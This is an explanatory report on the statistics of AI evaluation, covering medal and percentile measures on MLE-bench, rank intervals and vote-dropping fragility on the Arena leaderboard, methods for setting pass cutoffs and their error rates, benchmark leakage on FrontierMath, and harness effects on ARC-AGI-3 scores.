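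Most of the difference in percentile comes from invalid submissions, of which Base AIDE had 11 and Fusion had two. Among valid submissions, their mean percentiles were 47.0 and 49.1. If Base AIDE had kept its average of 47.0 and matched Fusion's rate of valid submissions, its overall figure would have been about 45. Fusion's main strength was that it usually produced a valid submission. That is useful, but medals don't measure it, because a broken file and a decent submission below bronze both earn no medal.

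When Ko and colleagues ran the agents for 12 hours instead of eight, Fusion's lead over Base AIDE shrank to 2.1 points, with a standard error of 3.1. So it isn't clear that Fusion is better when both have more time. Their chosen measure, mean percentile, also favours their own method, since all five policies beat Base AIDE on it in the eight-hour runs but only Pairwise won more medals. Still, their objections to gold counts hold whichever agent is best.

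### What percentiles gain and lose

Hambardzumyan and colleagues give three reasons for preferring percentiles to medal rates. A percentile allows finer comparisons, it reflects results at every level, and it avoids the jump at the medal cutoff, which amplifies noise in the average. They calculate it as

$$P = 100 \times \frac{N - R}{N - 1}$$

where $R$ is the agent's rank among $N$ entries. By this measure their agent averaged 81.5 after 24 hours on 30 MLE-bench contests, compared with 72.7 for the strongest rival.

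But a percentile is still a rank, so the density formula applies to it. Dividing the change in rank by the size of the field gives $f(s) \times d$, so where scores are crowded, a small gain in score still produces a large gain in percentile. In a contest on converting written English into its spoken form, Ko and colleagues found that an accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th. Those 2.6 points of accuracy span 41 percentile points, or about 107 of the 261 teams. An agent that must reach the 40th percentile could pass or fail because of a difference in accuracy that few users of the system would notice.

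Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026), in *AgentGA*, submitted successive versions of an agent's solutions to finished Kaggle contests. In one contest with about 1,900 teams, an AUC of 0.87862 ranked 123rd and 0.87898 ranked 18th. That difference of 0.00036 spans 105 places, enough to turn a clear fail into a clear pass at a top-5% cutoff. In another contest, where lower scores are better, five versions with scores from 0.24775 to 0.25063 all ranked 880th, which shows that a score can improve without changing the rank when few teams have similar scores.

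Tan and colleagues therefore warn against reading a percentile as a measure of how much better a solution is. They add that it doesn't measure human ability either, because a Kaggle leaderboard mixes serious competitors with casual entries and automated tools, in proportions that differ between contests.

Averaging over many contests reduces the effect of near-ties. The jump from 123rd to 18th adds 5.5 percentile points in its own contest, but only about a third of a point to the mean over the 16 contests that Tan and colleagues used. Such a jump can make a pass-or-fail decision unreliable if it is based on a single contest, but has little effect on one based on the mean.

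### Normalized scores

A normalized score puts each result on a common scale between two anchors, as min-max normalization does, but the anchors need not be other entrants' results. With a do-nothing submission at 0 and a perfect result at 100,

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{s - s_0}{s^* - s_0}$$

where $s_0$ is the do-nothing result and $s^*$ the perfect one. For AUC, doing nothing means a random ordering, which gets 0.5. In the cactus contest, 0.99996 becomes 99.99 and a perfect AUC becomes 100, so the jump from no medal to gold disappears. But the median team's 0.9991 becomes 99.8, which makes an ordinary result look outstanding.

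A perfect score is also far easier to reach in some contests than in others. Tam and colleagues calculated that the gold cutoff would fall at 99.65 on this scale in a contest on predicting outcomes from a table of data, but at only 10.23 in one on predicting which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer. People's preferences are hard to predict, so even a gold-level result in the second contest would lower an agent's average.

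Tam and colleagues therefore set 100 at the gold cutoff instead of at a perfect result. A score of 100 then always means gold level, but the scale again depends on how the human competitors did. It also magnifies errors wherever the gold cutoff is close to the score for doing nothing. In the chatbot contest, a change of 0.01 in the error measure changes the score by 0.9 points if 100 is a perfect result and by 8.9 points if 100 is the gold cutoff.

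Other papers anchor their scales differently. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses the worst and best human scores, so one very low score can stretch the scale. *MLS-Bench* (2026) puts the worst existing method at 0 and the best at 0.5, which leaves the upper half for methods that improve on the best. *iML* (2026) uses AUC without rescaling it, so random guessing gets 0.5. It keeps a separate score for each contest because an average can hide how an agent does on particular metrics.

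The choice of scale can decide who passes. An AUC of 0.90 in the bird contest becomes 80 on the scale from doing nothing to perfection, 92 on the scale from doing nothing to gold, and 90 if AUC is simply multiplied by 100. With a cutoff of 85, it would fail on the first scale and pass on the other two. On Kaggle, the same AUC would win bronze and just miss silver, which needs 0.9004.

Normalized scores are most useful for tracking modest progress on a fixed set of tasks. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used them in *AI Research Preference Models* to compare two ways of helping an agent choose its next experiment. The average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 with one and to 0.729 with the other. A medal count might have missed gains of that size, though we would still need their standard errors to judge whether they exceed the noise.

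### More runs

Repeating the runs makes the medal rate more reliable. A single attempt either reaches the cutoff or doesn't, but over many attempts, the share that reach it approaches the agent's chance of doing so, which changes gradually as the agent improves. Chan and colleagues ran most agents three times on each contest, o1-preview 16 times and GPT-4o 36 times. Each attempt can take up to 24 hours, so three runs of all 75 contests take up to 5,400 hours of machine time, and 16 runs take up to 28,800.

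*Praxist* (2026) runs each agent once per contest, which costs less than repeated runs. It therefore gives no estimate of how much its medal rates would vary between runs. Its developers decline to compare these rates with the public leaderboard, which averages several runs under different conditions.

Extra runs must count toward an average, since keeping only the best attempt rewards luck. The same model, o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9% of contests with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports at least one medal in 54 of the 75 contests over three runs, and rightly keeps that count separate from the medal rate per run.

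More runs don't correct for an unrepresentative test set, because all runs of a contest use the same one. They also don't help much where an agent almost never wins a medal, as in nine of Ko and colleagues' 17 contests. Lower cutoffs can help in such cases. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks that each had several thresholds, so that an agent could earn some credit for progress well short of the top.

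### The case for medals

Medals are still useful for comparing agents with people across contests whose metrics have no common scale. Chan and colleagues also report raw scores, but note that these are hard to combine. They also wanted a demanding measure, and only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests.

A percentile can also compare agents with people, but an average percentile doesn't show how often an agent does really well. A mean of 50 could come from an agent that always matches the median team, or from one that wins half its contests and comes last in the rest. The medal rate distinguishes these two agents, which matters to someone who wants to know whether agents can match experts.

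Gold medals are also less sensitive than percentiles to casual entrants. If 500 weak teams join a field of 1,000, an agent in 100th place rises from about the 90th percentile to the 93rd without improving. The gold cutoff moves by only one place, though the bronze cutoff moves by 50. For these reasons it makes sense to publish both measures. *MLEvolve* (2026) does this, reporting the average share of human competitors beaten alongside the medal rates. If a pass-or-fail decision can use only one, the medal rate is better for testing whether an agent achieves expert-level results, and the mean percentile is better for comparing agents that seldom win medals.

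### A check for any rank cutoff

Anyone with the list of scores can check how fragile a rank cutoff is.

1. Take the gap between the last entrant to pass and the first to fail, and divide it by the standard error of their difference. If the answer is below about 2, a fresh test could plausibly reverse them.
2. Count the entrants within one standard error of the cutoff on either side, and compare that number with the number of places.
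3. Count the entrants who share the last passing score. If they outnumber the places, everyone must match that score exactly, and lower grades may vanish as they did in the cactus contest.
4. If the ranking combines several tests or runs, leave out each one in turn and see whether the verdicts change.

Under the top-three rule in the six-system example, C and D are one question apart and the standard error of their difference is 9 to 12 questions, so the ratio of the gap to its standard error is only about 0.1. C, D and E are all within one standard error of the cutoff, so half the field is in doubt. No two systems share a score, and there is only one test to leave out. A and B are fairly safe in the top three and F is safely outside it, but which of C, D and E takes third place is close to random.

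## Putting an interval on a rank: AI model leaderboards

A leaderboard that lists system C as third doesn't show that D or E could easily have taken its place. It can show this uncertainty by giving each system a range of possible ranks. If we knew every system's true score, we would know every rank, so any uncertainty about the ranks must come from uncertainty about the scores, as Rising argues. We can therefore start from the confidence intervals for the scores when working out a range for each rank.

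### From score intervals to a rank spread

Arena, the voting site once called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena, publishes such a range for every model and calls it the rank spread. For a model M,

$$\text{best rank} = 1 + \text{number of other models whose lower bound is above M's upper bound}$$

$$\text{worst rank} = 1 + \text{number of other models whose upper bound is above M's lower bound}$$

M's best rank is the rank it would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom of its own. M's worst rank is the rank it would have in the opposite case.

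C's 95% interval runs from 77.6% to 84.4%. C's best rank is 1 because none of the other five systems has a lower bound above 84.4%; the highest is A's, at 83.0%. C's worst rank is 6 because all five have upper bounds above 77.6%, though F's is only 77.8%. Under this rule, the test does not rule out any of the six ranks for C.

| System | Score | 95% interval | Rank spread | Rank under Arena's former rule |
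|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.0% | 83.0–89.0% | 1–5 | 1 |
| B | 83.4% | 80.1–86.7% | 1–5 | 1 |
| C | 81.0% | 77.6–84.4% | 1–6 | 1 |
| D | 80.8% | 77.3–84.3% | 1–6 | 1 |
| E | 80.6% | 77.1–84.1% | 1–6 | 1 |
| F | 74.0% | 70.2–77.8% | 3–6 | 3 |

The last column shows the rank each model would have had under Arena's old method, which used the best-rank formula alone. Five of these systems would have shared first place, and F would have been third. Arena now gives each model a unique rank by score and prints the rank spread beside it.

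It also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is too broad a test. A's spread is 1–5 and F's is 3–6, so they would count as tied, even though the bottom of A's score interval is five points above the top of F's. F can be third only if A and B take the first two places, which a list of separate ranges doesn't show.

Rising works with whole rankings. A ranking counts as possible if one can pick a value from each system's interval and get that order. Six systems can finish in 720 different orders, and the intervals in the table require only that A and B both finish above F. A third of the orders, 240, meet that condition. Rising uses this share to measure how uncertain a ranking is.

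### Why overlapping intervals overstate the doubt

C could be last, according to its rank spread, because its interval overlaps F's by about 0.3 points. But C leads F by 7 points, and the standard error of that lead is

$$SE_{C-F} = \sqrt{1.75^2 + 1.96^2} \approx 2.63$$

so C is ahead by about 2.7 standard errors. If the two were equally good, C would get a lead that large on only about one test in 250.

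Checking whether two 95% intervals overlap is a stricter test than comparing the scores directly. The intervals separate only when the lead exceeds $1.96 \times (SE_C + SE_F)$, which is 7.3 points here. A direct comparison at the same level requires a lead of $1.96 \times \sqrt{SE_C^2 + SE_F^2}$, or 5.2 points. The second figure is always smaller because the direct comparison accounts for how unlikely it is that C was very lucky and F very unlucky on the same test. When the two standard errors are equal, the overlap test requires a lead about 1.41 times as large.

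Treating any overlap between intervals as a tie is therefore a mistake, often called the overlap fallacy. For a single pair of models, inferring a difference from intervals that don't overlap is sound, because a lead big enough to separate the intervals is more than big enough to pass a direct comparison.

The overlap test can still give the right answer. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's reply to a critical paper about the site, covers a dispute over a model that was submitted twice and received different scores, 1,069 (±27) and 1,054 (+18/−22). LMArena attributed the gap to noise because the intervals overlap. A direct comparison supports this, since the gap is only about 0.9 standard errors.

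Separate intervals also can't account for pairing. If the six systems' results had a correlation of 0.5, C's lead over F would be about 3.75 standard errors, but the intervals in the table would be the same.

### One rank or all of them

A better range for C's rank uses the differences directly. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-step method and a software package for calculating this range.

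1. Calculate the entrant's lead or deficit against each of the others, with the standard error of each difference.
2. Put an interval around every difference, wide enough that all of them hold together at the 95% level.
3. Count the entrants that are clearly better and those that are clearly worse, meaning that the whole interval lies on one side of zero.

With $p$ entrants, the range is then

$$\text{from } 1 + N_{\text{better}} \text{ to } p - N_{\text{worse}}$$

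The intervals in the second step must be wider than usual because any of several comparisons could be wrong. Chetverikov and colleagues find the width by simulating the errors and seeing how large the largest one tends to be. A simpler and slightly more cautious method splits the 5% risk equally among the comparisons. C has five rivals, so each interval gets a 1% risk and extends 2.58 standard errors. C's lead over F exceeds that, but A's lead over C, about 2.1 standard errors, doesn't. C's range is therefore 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 6. F's range is 5 to 6 instead of 3 to 6, though its deficit against D only just exceeds 2.58 standard errors.

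Chetverikov and colleagues apply the method to PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Each country tests only a sample of its students, so its score has a standard error. Based on the 2018 maths scores of 37 countries, the United Kingdom's estimated rank is 13th, with a 95% range from 7th to 23rd.

That range is for a reader who wants to know only about the United Kingdom. A reader who looked up such a range for all 37 countries might find about two that missed the true rank. Being 95% confident that every range is right at once requires intervals that hold together for all 666 pairs of countries. Germany's range on this stricter basis is 7 to 24. Colombia's range contains only last place, and the ranges for Mexico and Chile contain two ranks each. The wide ranges are in the middle, where scores are close together.

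The six systems form 15 pairs, so sharing the risk among all of them requires intervals of 2.94 standard errors. C's lead over F is now too small to count, so C's range goes back to 1–6, and all six ranges match the rank spreads in the table. The match is a coincidence of the field's size. Arena's overlap test requires a lead of roughly 2.8 standard errors when two models are measured about equally well, which is much more than one comparison needs and about right for all the comparisons among six systems. A field of 100 models has 4,950 pairs, and sharing the risk among them requires about 4.4 standard errors, so Arena's rule is too lenient there for anyone who wants every spread on the page to be right.

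One remedy keeps the counting rule but widens the score intervals so that, at the stated confidence level, they all contain their true scores at once. Chandra and Xie (2025), in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, credit it to Klein and colleagues (2020). With six systems, each interval would extend about 2.64 standard errors. B's interval would then overlap F's, so B's rank range would grow to 1–6 and F's to 2–6. The guarantee is sound, but checking for overlap still ignores information that testing the score differences directly would use.

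Most methods for ranks also assume samples large enough for the errors to follow a bell curve. That is reasonable for 500 questions but doubtful for 30. Chandra and Xie add that the usual large-sample theory doesn't apply to estimated ranks, and that the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the data, can fail for them too. Their method instead simulates the random noise behind the results to work out which rankings could have produced the data. The resulting set contains the true ranking at the stated rate whatever the sample size, provided the noise has a known distribution. This makes the range more trustworthy, but it can't separate C from D because the 500 answers don't contain the evidence to do so.

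### How votes become scores

Arena turns its users' votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each model $i$ has a score $\theta_i$, and the chance that it beats model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model's chance rises with its lead. On the scale that Arena displays, a model with a 10-point lead wins about 51.4% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable, counting a tied vote as half a win for each side.

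All the scores are calculated together, so a vote between two models can affect the order of two others. Surprising votes matter most. If the method gives a strong model a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers the model's score about 19 times as much as a win would raise it.

Withdrawing a model can also reorder the ones that remain. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, removed one well-connected model and all its votes, 6.2% of the total, from a set of Chatbot Arena data. This changed the ranks of 28 other models, one of them by ten places.

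### Dropping a handful of votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes one would have to remove to change which model ranks first. Testing every possible set of votes is impractical, since 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs alone. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the votes that contribute most to it, and recalculates the scores to check whether the order has changed. Any change it finds is therefore real, but it may miss a set of votes whose removal would change the order.

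| Data | Votes or games | Removals that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. GPT-4-1106-preview had lost those votes to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed the top five by swapping the models in fifth and sixth place. These models are from the GPT-4 era, so the result doesn't show which model leads today, but any leaderboard with a near-tie at the top has the same problem.

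MT-bench, a set of 80 questions written to tell models apart, was much sturdier. Huang and colleagues suggest that its carefully designed questions and expert judges may be the reason. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because MT-bench results were also far sturdier than Chatbot Arena's when an AI was the judge. MT-bench also compares only six models, which leaves more room for clear gaps between them. Basketball also suggests that the quality of the judging isn't the whole explanation, since nobody votes on who won a game, yet 17 results out of nearly 110,000 decided which team came first.

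The test looks for the worst case, and removing votes at random has far less effect. When Huang and colleagues randomly removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On the other datasets, the top model stayed first in every trial.

That 77% allows a rough estimate of how close the two GPT-4 models were. Removing a random 1% of the data typically shifts a lead by about a tenth of its standard error, so a lead that reverses in 23% of such trials must be only about 0.07 standard errors. C's lead over D is 0.08 standard errors and is just as easy to overturn, since removing two questions that C got right and D got wrong would put D ahead. The figure of two votes in 57,477 is therefore mostly what one should expect from a near-tie.

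The percentages also depend on the number of votes. Suppose two models meet in 10,000 votes and one leads by two standard errors. That is a lead of 200 wins, and removing 2% of the votes could erase it. With a million votes, a lead of two standard errors is 2,000 wins, and removing 0.2% could erase it. Large datasets therefore look more fragile in percentage terms even when the lead is just as statistically secure.

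Still, the test can find weaknesses that confidence intervals miss. An interval usually assumes that the votes are independent draws from one population, but on a public website the same people may vote many times and choose their own questions. If a lead depends on two odd votes, the test identifies them, and they are worth reading.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues searched the same 57,477 votes with a related method and had to remove five or reverse three to change the leader. The two studies may treat tied votes differently, which could explain why the other study needed to remove only two.

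Using intervals makes a ranking harder to overturn, but removing a small number of votes can still change it. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also required the challenger's lower bound to rise above the incumbent's upper bound, which took about 13 times as many changes on average. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, it took 19 removals instead of two. Huang and colleagues tested Arena's former interval-based rank and found that removing 29 votes changed the set of joint leaders. On Search Arena, where models answer using web search, the interval-based top rank was easier to change than the plain one, taking 25 removals rather than 61. A very small change can make two intervals start or stop overlapping, so a rule based on overlap also has a sharp cutoff.

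### Arena's answers to its critics

The Leaderboard Illusion, the paper that prompted LMArena's reply, was mainly about companies that test many versions of a model in private and publish the best. It argued that this inflates scores, since the best of many noisy results is partly lucky. LMArena answered that this advantage shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive after a model's release. It put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

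The site has made several changes that are also relevant to the data-dropping result. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 the site began filtering out users with statistically anomalous voting patterns and marking some newly released models' scores as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. In May 2026 it started counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats, to narrow the intervals and stabilise the ranks sooner. These votes favoured the model shown on the left and models from the same company as the one the user had been talking to, so Arena corrected for both biases. LMArena has also published its ranking code, which reweights the data to treat models with few comparisons fairly.

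More votes help when one model really is better. But if the lead is 0.07 standard errors and the measured gap is the true one, raising the lead to two standard errors would take about 800 times as many votes. Filtering out careless voters may remove some of the odd results on which a narrow lead depends, but two models that users like equally will keep changing places. The rank spread represents that case more accurately because it shows that the order is unsettled.

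### Three ways to set a top-N gate

Once each entrant has a range of ranks, a gate that admits "the top three" can use the estimated rank, the best possible rank or the worst possible rank. The table applies each of these rules to the six systems' rank spreads and shows how large N must be for the United Kingdom to pass a top-N gate on the PISA maths scores.

| Rank that must be in the top N | Systems that pass with N = 3 | Smallest N that passes the UK |
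|---|---|---|
| Best possible | A, B, C, D, E, F | 7 |
| Estimated | A, B, C | 13 |
| Worst possible | none | 23 |

Of these, only the estimated rank fills exactly three places. It favours neither the entrants nor the people who rely on the verdict, but in a near-tie it benefits whichever entrant was lucky.

A cutoff on each entrant's best possible rank favours the entrants, since it passes everyone whom the data can't exclude from the top N. In the PISA example, Chetverikov and colleagues find that 12 countries could be among the true top five. One is Switzerland, which scored 515.3, less than a tenth of a standard error below fifth-placed Poland's 515.6. It seems fair not to fail Switzerland over so small a difference.

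But this gate favors entrants with little data. If F had answered only 50 questions and got 37 right, its score would still be 74%, but its interval would reach up to 86.2% and its best possible rank would improve from 3 to 1. A developer could therefore gain by having its model tested less. Anyone who uses this gate should require a minimum number of questions or votes.

A gate on the worst possible rank favours the people who rely on the verdict, because an entrant passes only if the data show that it belongs in the top N. Thorough testing helps an entrant pass, but having close rivals counts against it. Four equally excellent systems could never pass a top-three gate, however long the test, because it could not show that any of them was better than another. A new entrant can also make it harder for existing ones to pass. If G joined with 408 right answers, C's worst possible rank would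 drop from 6 to 7, while its best possible rank would stay at 1.

These effects reverse if being in the top three brings extra safeguards instead of a prize. Judging systems by their best possible rank would then put safeguards on all six, and judging them by their worst possible rank would put safeguards on none, so the choice between the two depends on who should bear the burden of proof.

How the range is calculated can matter as much as which end of it is used. F passes the best-possible gate with a rank spread of 3–6, but fails if it is judged alone by direct comparisons, which give 5–6. F has to stay on a list meant to include all of the true top three, because the comparisons must then allow for all 15 pairs. Pairing the answers could separate the systems more clearly without adding any questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between the systems' results, A would be clearly better than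 C, D, E and F even after allowing for all 15 pairs, and the other five systems would all be clearly better than F. A's range would be 1–2 and F would be sixth, so the worst-possible gate would pass A and the best-possible gate would pass every system except F.

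## Setting a score cutoff and finding its error rate

Under a score cutoff, C no longer has to beat D or E, but someone has to choose the number. The 80% in the six-system example is just a round figure. Whoever sets a cutoff can defend it by asking experts how a barely adequate candidate would score, looking at how people score on the same test, or estimating how much harm a system could cause at each skill level.

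Setting a cutoff by any of these methods means choosing one, not discovering one that already exists. NCME's *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025) describes the choice as inherently judgemental, but says a good procedure can make it rational and consistent. It also gives Kane's distinction between a passing score, which is a point on the scale, and a performance standard, which is the lowest level of performance that is adequate for some purpose. Two people can agree that a tax assistant should be as reliable as a newly qualified adviser and still disagree about whether that means 76% or 84%. Zieky and Perie's ETS manual, *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, likewise accepts that there is no perfect way to set a cutoff.

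### Judging a borderline candidate

Many exam boards use the Angoff method, which has four steps in the account given by *Insights into the Angoff method*.

1. A panel of expert judges pictures a candidate who is only just competent.
2. For each question, each judge estimates the share of such candidates who would answer correctly.
3. Each judge's estimates, added up over all the questions, give that judge's cutoff.
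4. The average of the judges' cutoffs becomes the cutoff for the test.

Suppose three judges rate the 500 questions and their totals are 391, 398 and 411. The average is 400, or 80%. Ricker, who reviewed the method, takes the standard deviation of the judges' totals as the standard error of the cutoff, which here is about 10 questions. But the standard deviation measures how much one judge's total tends to differ from the average. The usual formula for the standard error of an average divides it by the square root of the number of judges, which gives about 6. By either figure, the uncertainty in the cutoff is larger than C's margin of five questions.

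In the modified Angoff method, judges see one another's ratings and then rate the questions again, which can change the cutoff a lot. *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* reports that a panel for the Korean medical licensing exam lowered its cutoff from 217 to 198 of 320 questions (67.8% to 61.9%) over five rounds. That drop of 19 questions is more than twice the standard error of a score near the cutoff, which is about 8.5 questions.

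The later rounds brought little further change, but judges can agree and still be wrong. In earlier research cited in *Insights into the Angoff method*, group discussion without test results brought the judges' estimates closer together but no closer to the share of examinees who answered correctly. *Angoff anchor statements* traces the difficulty to the instruction to imagine a "minimally acceptable candidate", because the estimates depend on what judges picture.

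An Angoff cutoff can justify the claim that experts would expect a barely competent person to reach it. Reaching it is weaker evidence of competence for an AI system, because skills that go together in people may not go together in a machine. For example, judges who rate questions on tax law may assume that anyone who knows the law can also read a form properly.

Exam boards also care about how many people fail. In the Hofstee method, each judge names the lowest and highest acceptable cutoff and the lowest and highest acceptable failure rate. The board then sets the cutoff using those limits and the candidates' actual scores, so it is partly a rank cutoff. *Standard setting*, which compares two methods on a psychiatry exam for 78 medical students, includes a more clearly relative method that puts the pass mark one standard deviation below an adjusted mean. If scores follow a bell curve, about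 16% of students, or 12 of the 78, fail regardless of how much psychiatry the group knows.

### Using people's results

A human baseline is based on the results of real people rather than an imagined candidate. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which players must work out the rules for themselves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games' makers tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A model's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with that baseline.

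"Human level" can still mean very different cutoffs. ARC Prize notes that people can solve all the games, which might suggest a cutoff of 100%. But the baseline for a level ignores players who didn't finish it, and OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored 48%. A system that scored 60% would be well above the average tester but well below 100%.

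A human baseline can justify a claim that a system does a task about as well as a particular group of people, but it doesn't show that those people do it well enough. It is also a doubtful threshold for danger, since a system no better than a skilled person may still be dangerous if it gives that person's skill to thousands of others.

### Working back from the harm

Analysts can instead set a danger threshold by working backward from the event it is meant to prevent. Suppose safeguards cost \$1 million a year and would prevent an accident that costs \$1 billion. They are worth having if the yearly chance of the accident is above 1 in 1,000. If analysts think the chance is 1 in 10,000 for a system that scores 70% and rises tenfold with every 10 points, the threshold should be 80%.

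This ties the threshold to the purpose of the gate, but the evidence for it is hard to get because nobody has a long record of accidents at each score. If the analysts' estimate of the chance is wrong by a factor of three, the threshold should be about 5 points higher or lower. A better test of C would not reduce this error in the threshold, which is nearly three times C's standard error.

### The chance of passing

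Even if 400 right answers is exactly the right cutoff, the gate will sometimes give the wrong verdict. A system with true ability $p$, the true value behind its measured score, passes with a probability of about

$$P(\text{pass}) \approx 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{399.5 - 500p}{\sqrt{500p(1-p)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the share of a bell curve below a given point. The 399.5 stands halfway between the highest failing score and the lowest passing one.

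The chance of passing forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against true ability. It stays close to zero up to a true ability of about 75%, then climbs steeply, reaching 31% at 79%, 52% at 80% and 73% at 81%. By 85% it is above 99% and almost flat again. The chance of passing therefore rises gradually with true ability, even though the verdict switches from fail to pass between scores of 399 and 400.

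If C's true ability is the 81.0% that it scored, it would fail about 27% of fresh tests, and each would be a false fail because its true ability is above the cutoff. A system with a true ability of 79% would get a false pass on 31% of tests. At a danger threshold, where reaching the cutoff triggers safeguards, false passes and false fails switch places, so a system at 81% would escape the safeguards on 27% of tests.

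More questions make the curve steeper. The table gives the chance of scoring at least 80% on tests of different lengths.

| True ability | 100 questions | 500 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 79% | 45% | 31% | 14% |
| 80% | 55% | 52% | 51% |
| 81% | 65% | 73% | 88% |
| 85% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

On the 100-question test, a system at 75% has about a 1 in 7 chance of passing, and one at 85% has about a 1 in 16 chance of failing. With 2,000 questions, both are practically certain to get the right verdict. A system whose ability is exactly 80% has about an even chance of passing however long the test is, but the verdict matters least for such a system.

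### Classification accuracy

The curve gives the error rate for one system at a time. Educational testers also want a figure for everyone who takes the test, which they call classification accuracy. It is the share of test-takers whose pass-or-fail result matches the one they would get from their true score.

If test-takers are spread evenly near the cutoff, with a share $g$ of them per question,

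$$\text{share misclassified} \approx 0.8 \times g \times SE$$

where $SE$ is the standard error in questions. The 0.8 comes from adding up the chance of a wrong verdict at every distance from the cutoff, on both sides.

Figures from the Korean licensing exam allow a rough estimate of the error rate. The panel also used the Hofstee method, which first put the cutoff at 208 questions, with 7.92% of candidates failing, and after the second round at 204, with 6.68% failing. So 1.24% of candidates scored between the two cutoffs, or about 0.31% per question. With a standard error of 8.5 questions, about 2% of candidates would get the wrong result, for a classification accuracy of about 98%.

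The overall error rate of 2% is low largely because most candidates score far from the cutoff and would pass on almost any version of the exam. About half of the errors would be false fails, or 1% of all candidates. Since only 7 or 8% of candidates fail, roughly one fail in seven would be a mistake.

The six AI systems are clustered much more closely around their cutoff. If their measured scores are their true abilities, a fresh 500-question test would misclassify about one of the six on average, nearly always C, D or E, so the classification accuracy would be only about 84%. Accuracy depends on who takes the test, so quoting a figure like 98% without saying who took it would be misleading.

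### Errors that more questions don't fix

These calculations cover only the luck in which questions come up and how a system answers them, which includes some of the variation between runs. In one comparison from *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers the hardest part of a maths test run by the research institute Epoch AI, the model GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but only four were the same. The standard error already allows for this variation where each answer varies independently.

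The stated error doesn't allow for a fault that affects many answers in one run. When Epoch tested Grok 4 on the same 48 problems, network errors or timeouts affected 8 of them, and most of these failures were counted as wrong answers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The published score was 2%, give or take 2 points. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, it would have scored about 19%. That is unlikely, but the stated error doesn't account for any of the possible loss.

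Leaked questions usually push scores up. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to most of it, but Epoch AI holds some back as a check. According to Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, on Tiers 1–3, the main part of the test, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4 it did worse on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 25% of them and 55% of the rest. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

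This is only slightly reassuring, because Epoch had kept back just 53 solutions on Tiers 1–3. The standard error of the 10-point gap is therefore about 7.5 points, and a leak worth several points could easily go unnoticed. Answers can also turn up in sources that a problem's author doesn't know about. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved one Tier 4 problem with the help of one such source, a 2011 preprint.

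### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It gives the model the questions, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which shortens a long conversation while preserving its content. The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap between the harnesses appears at every level.

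| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With a cutoff of 80%, Astra would fail at every level of effort in one harness and pass at every level in the other. Luck with the questions can't plausibly explain that difference. Across effort levels, scores vary by 45 points with the Standard harness but only about 3 points with the Provider Adapter.

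OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. OpenAI recommends testing with these settings because its products use them. The company benefits from the higher scores, but its argument is sound for anyone who wants to know how the product will perform. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare companies like for like, and now reports both sets of results.

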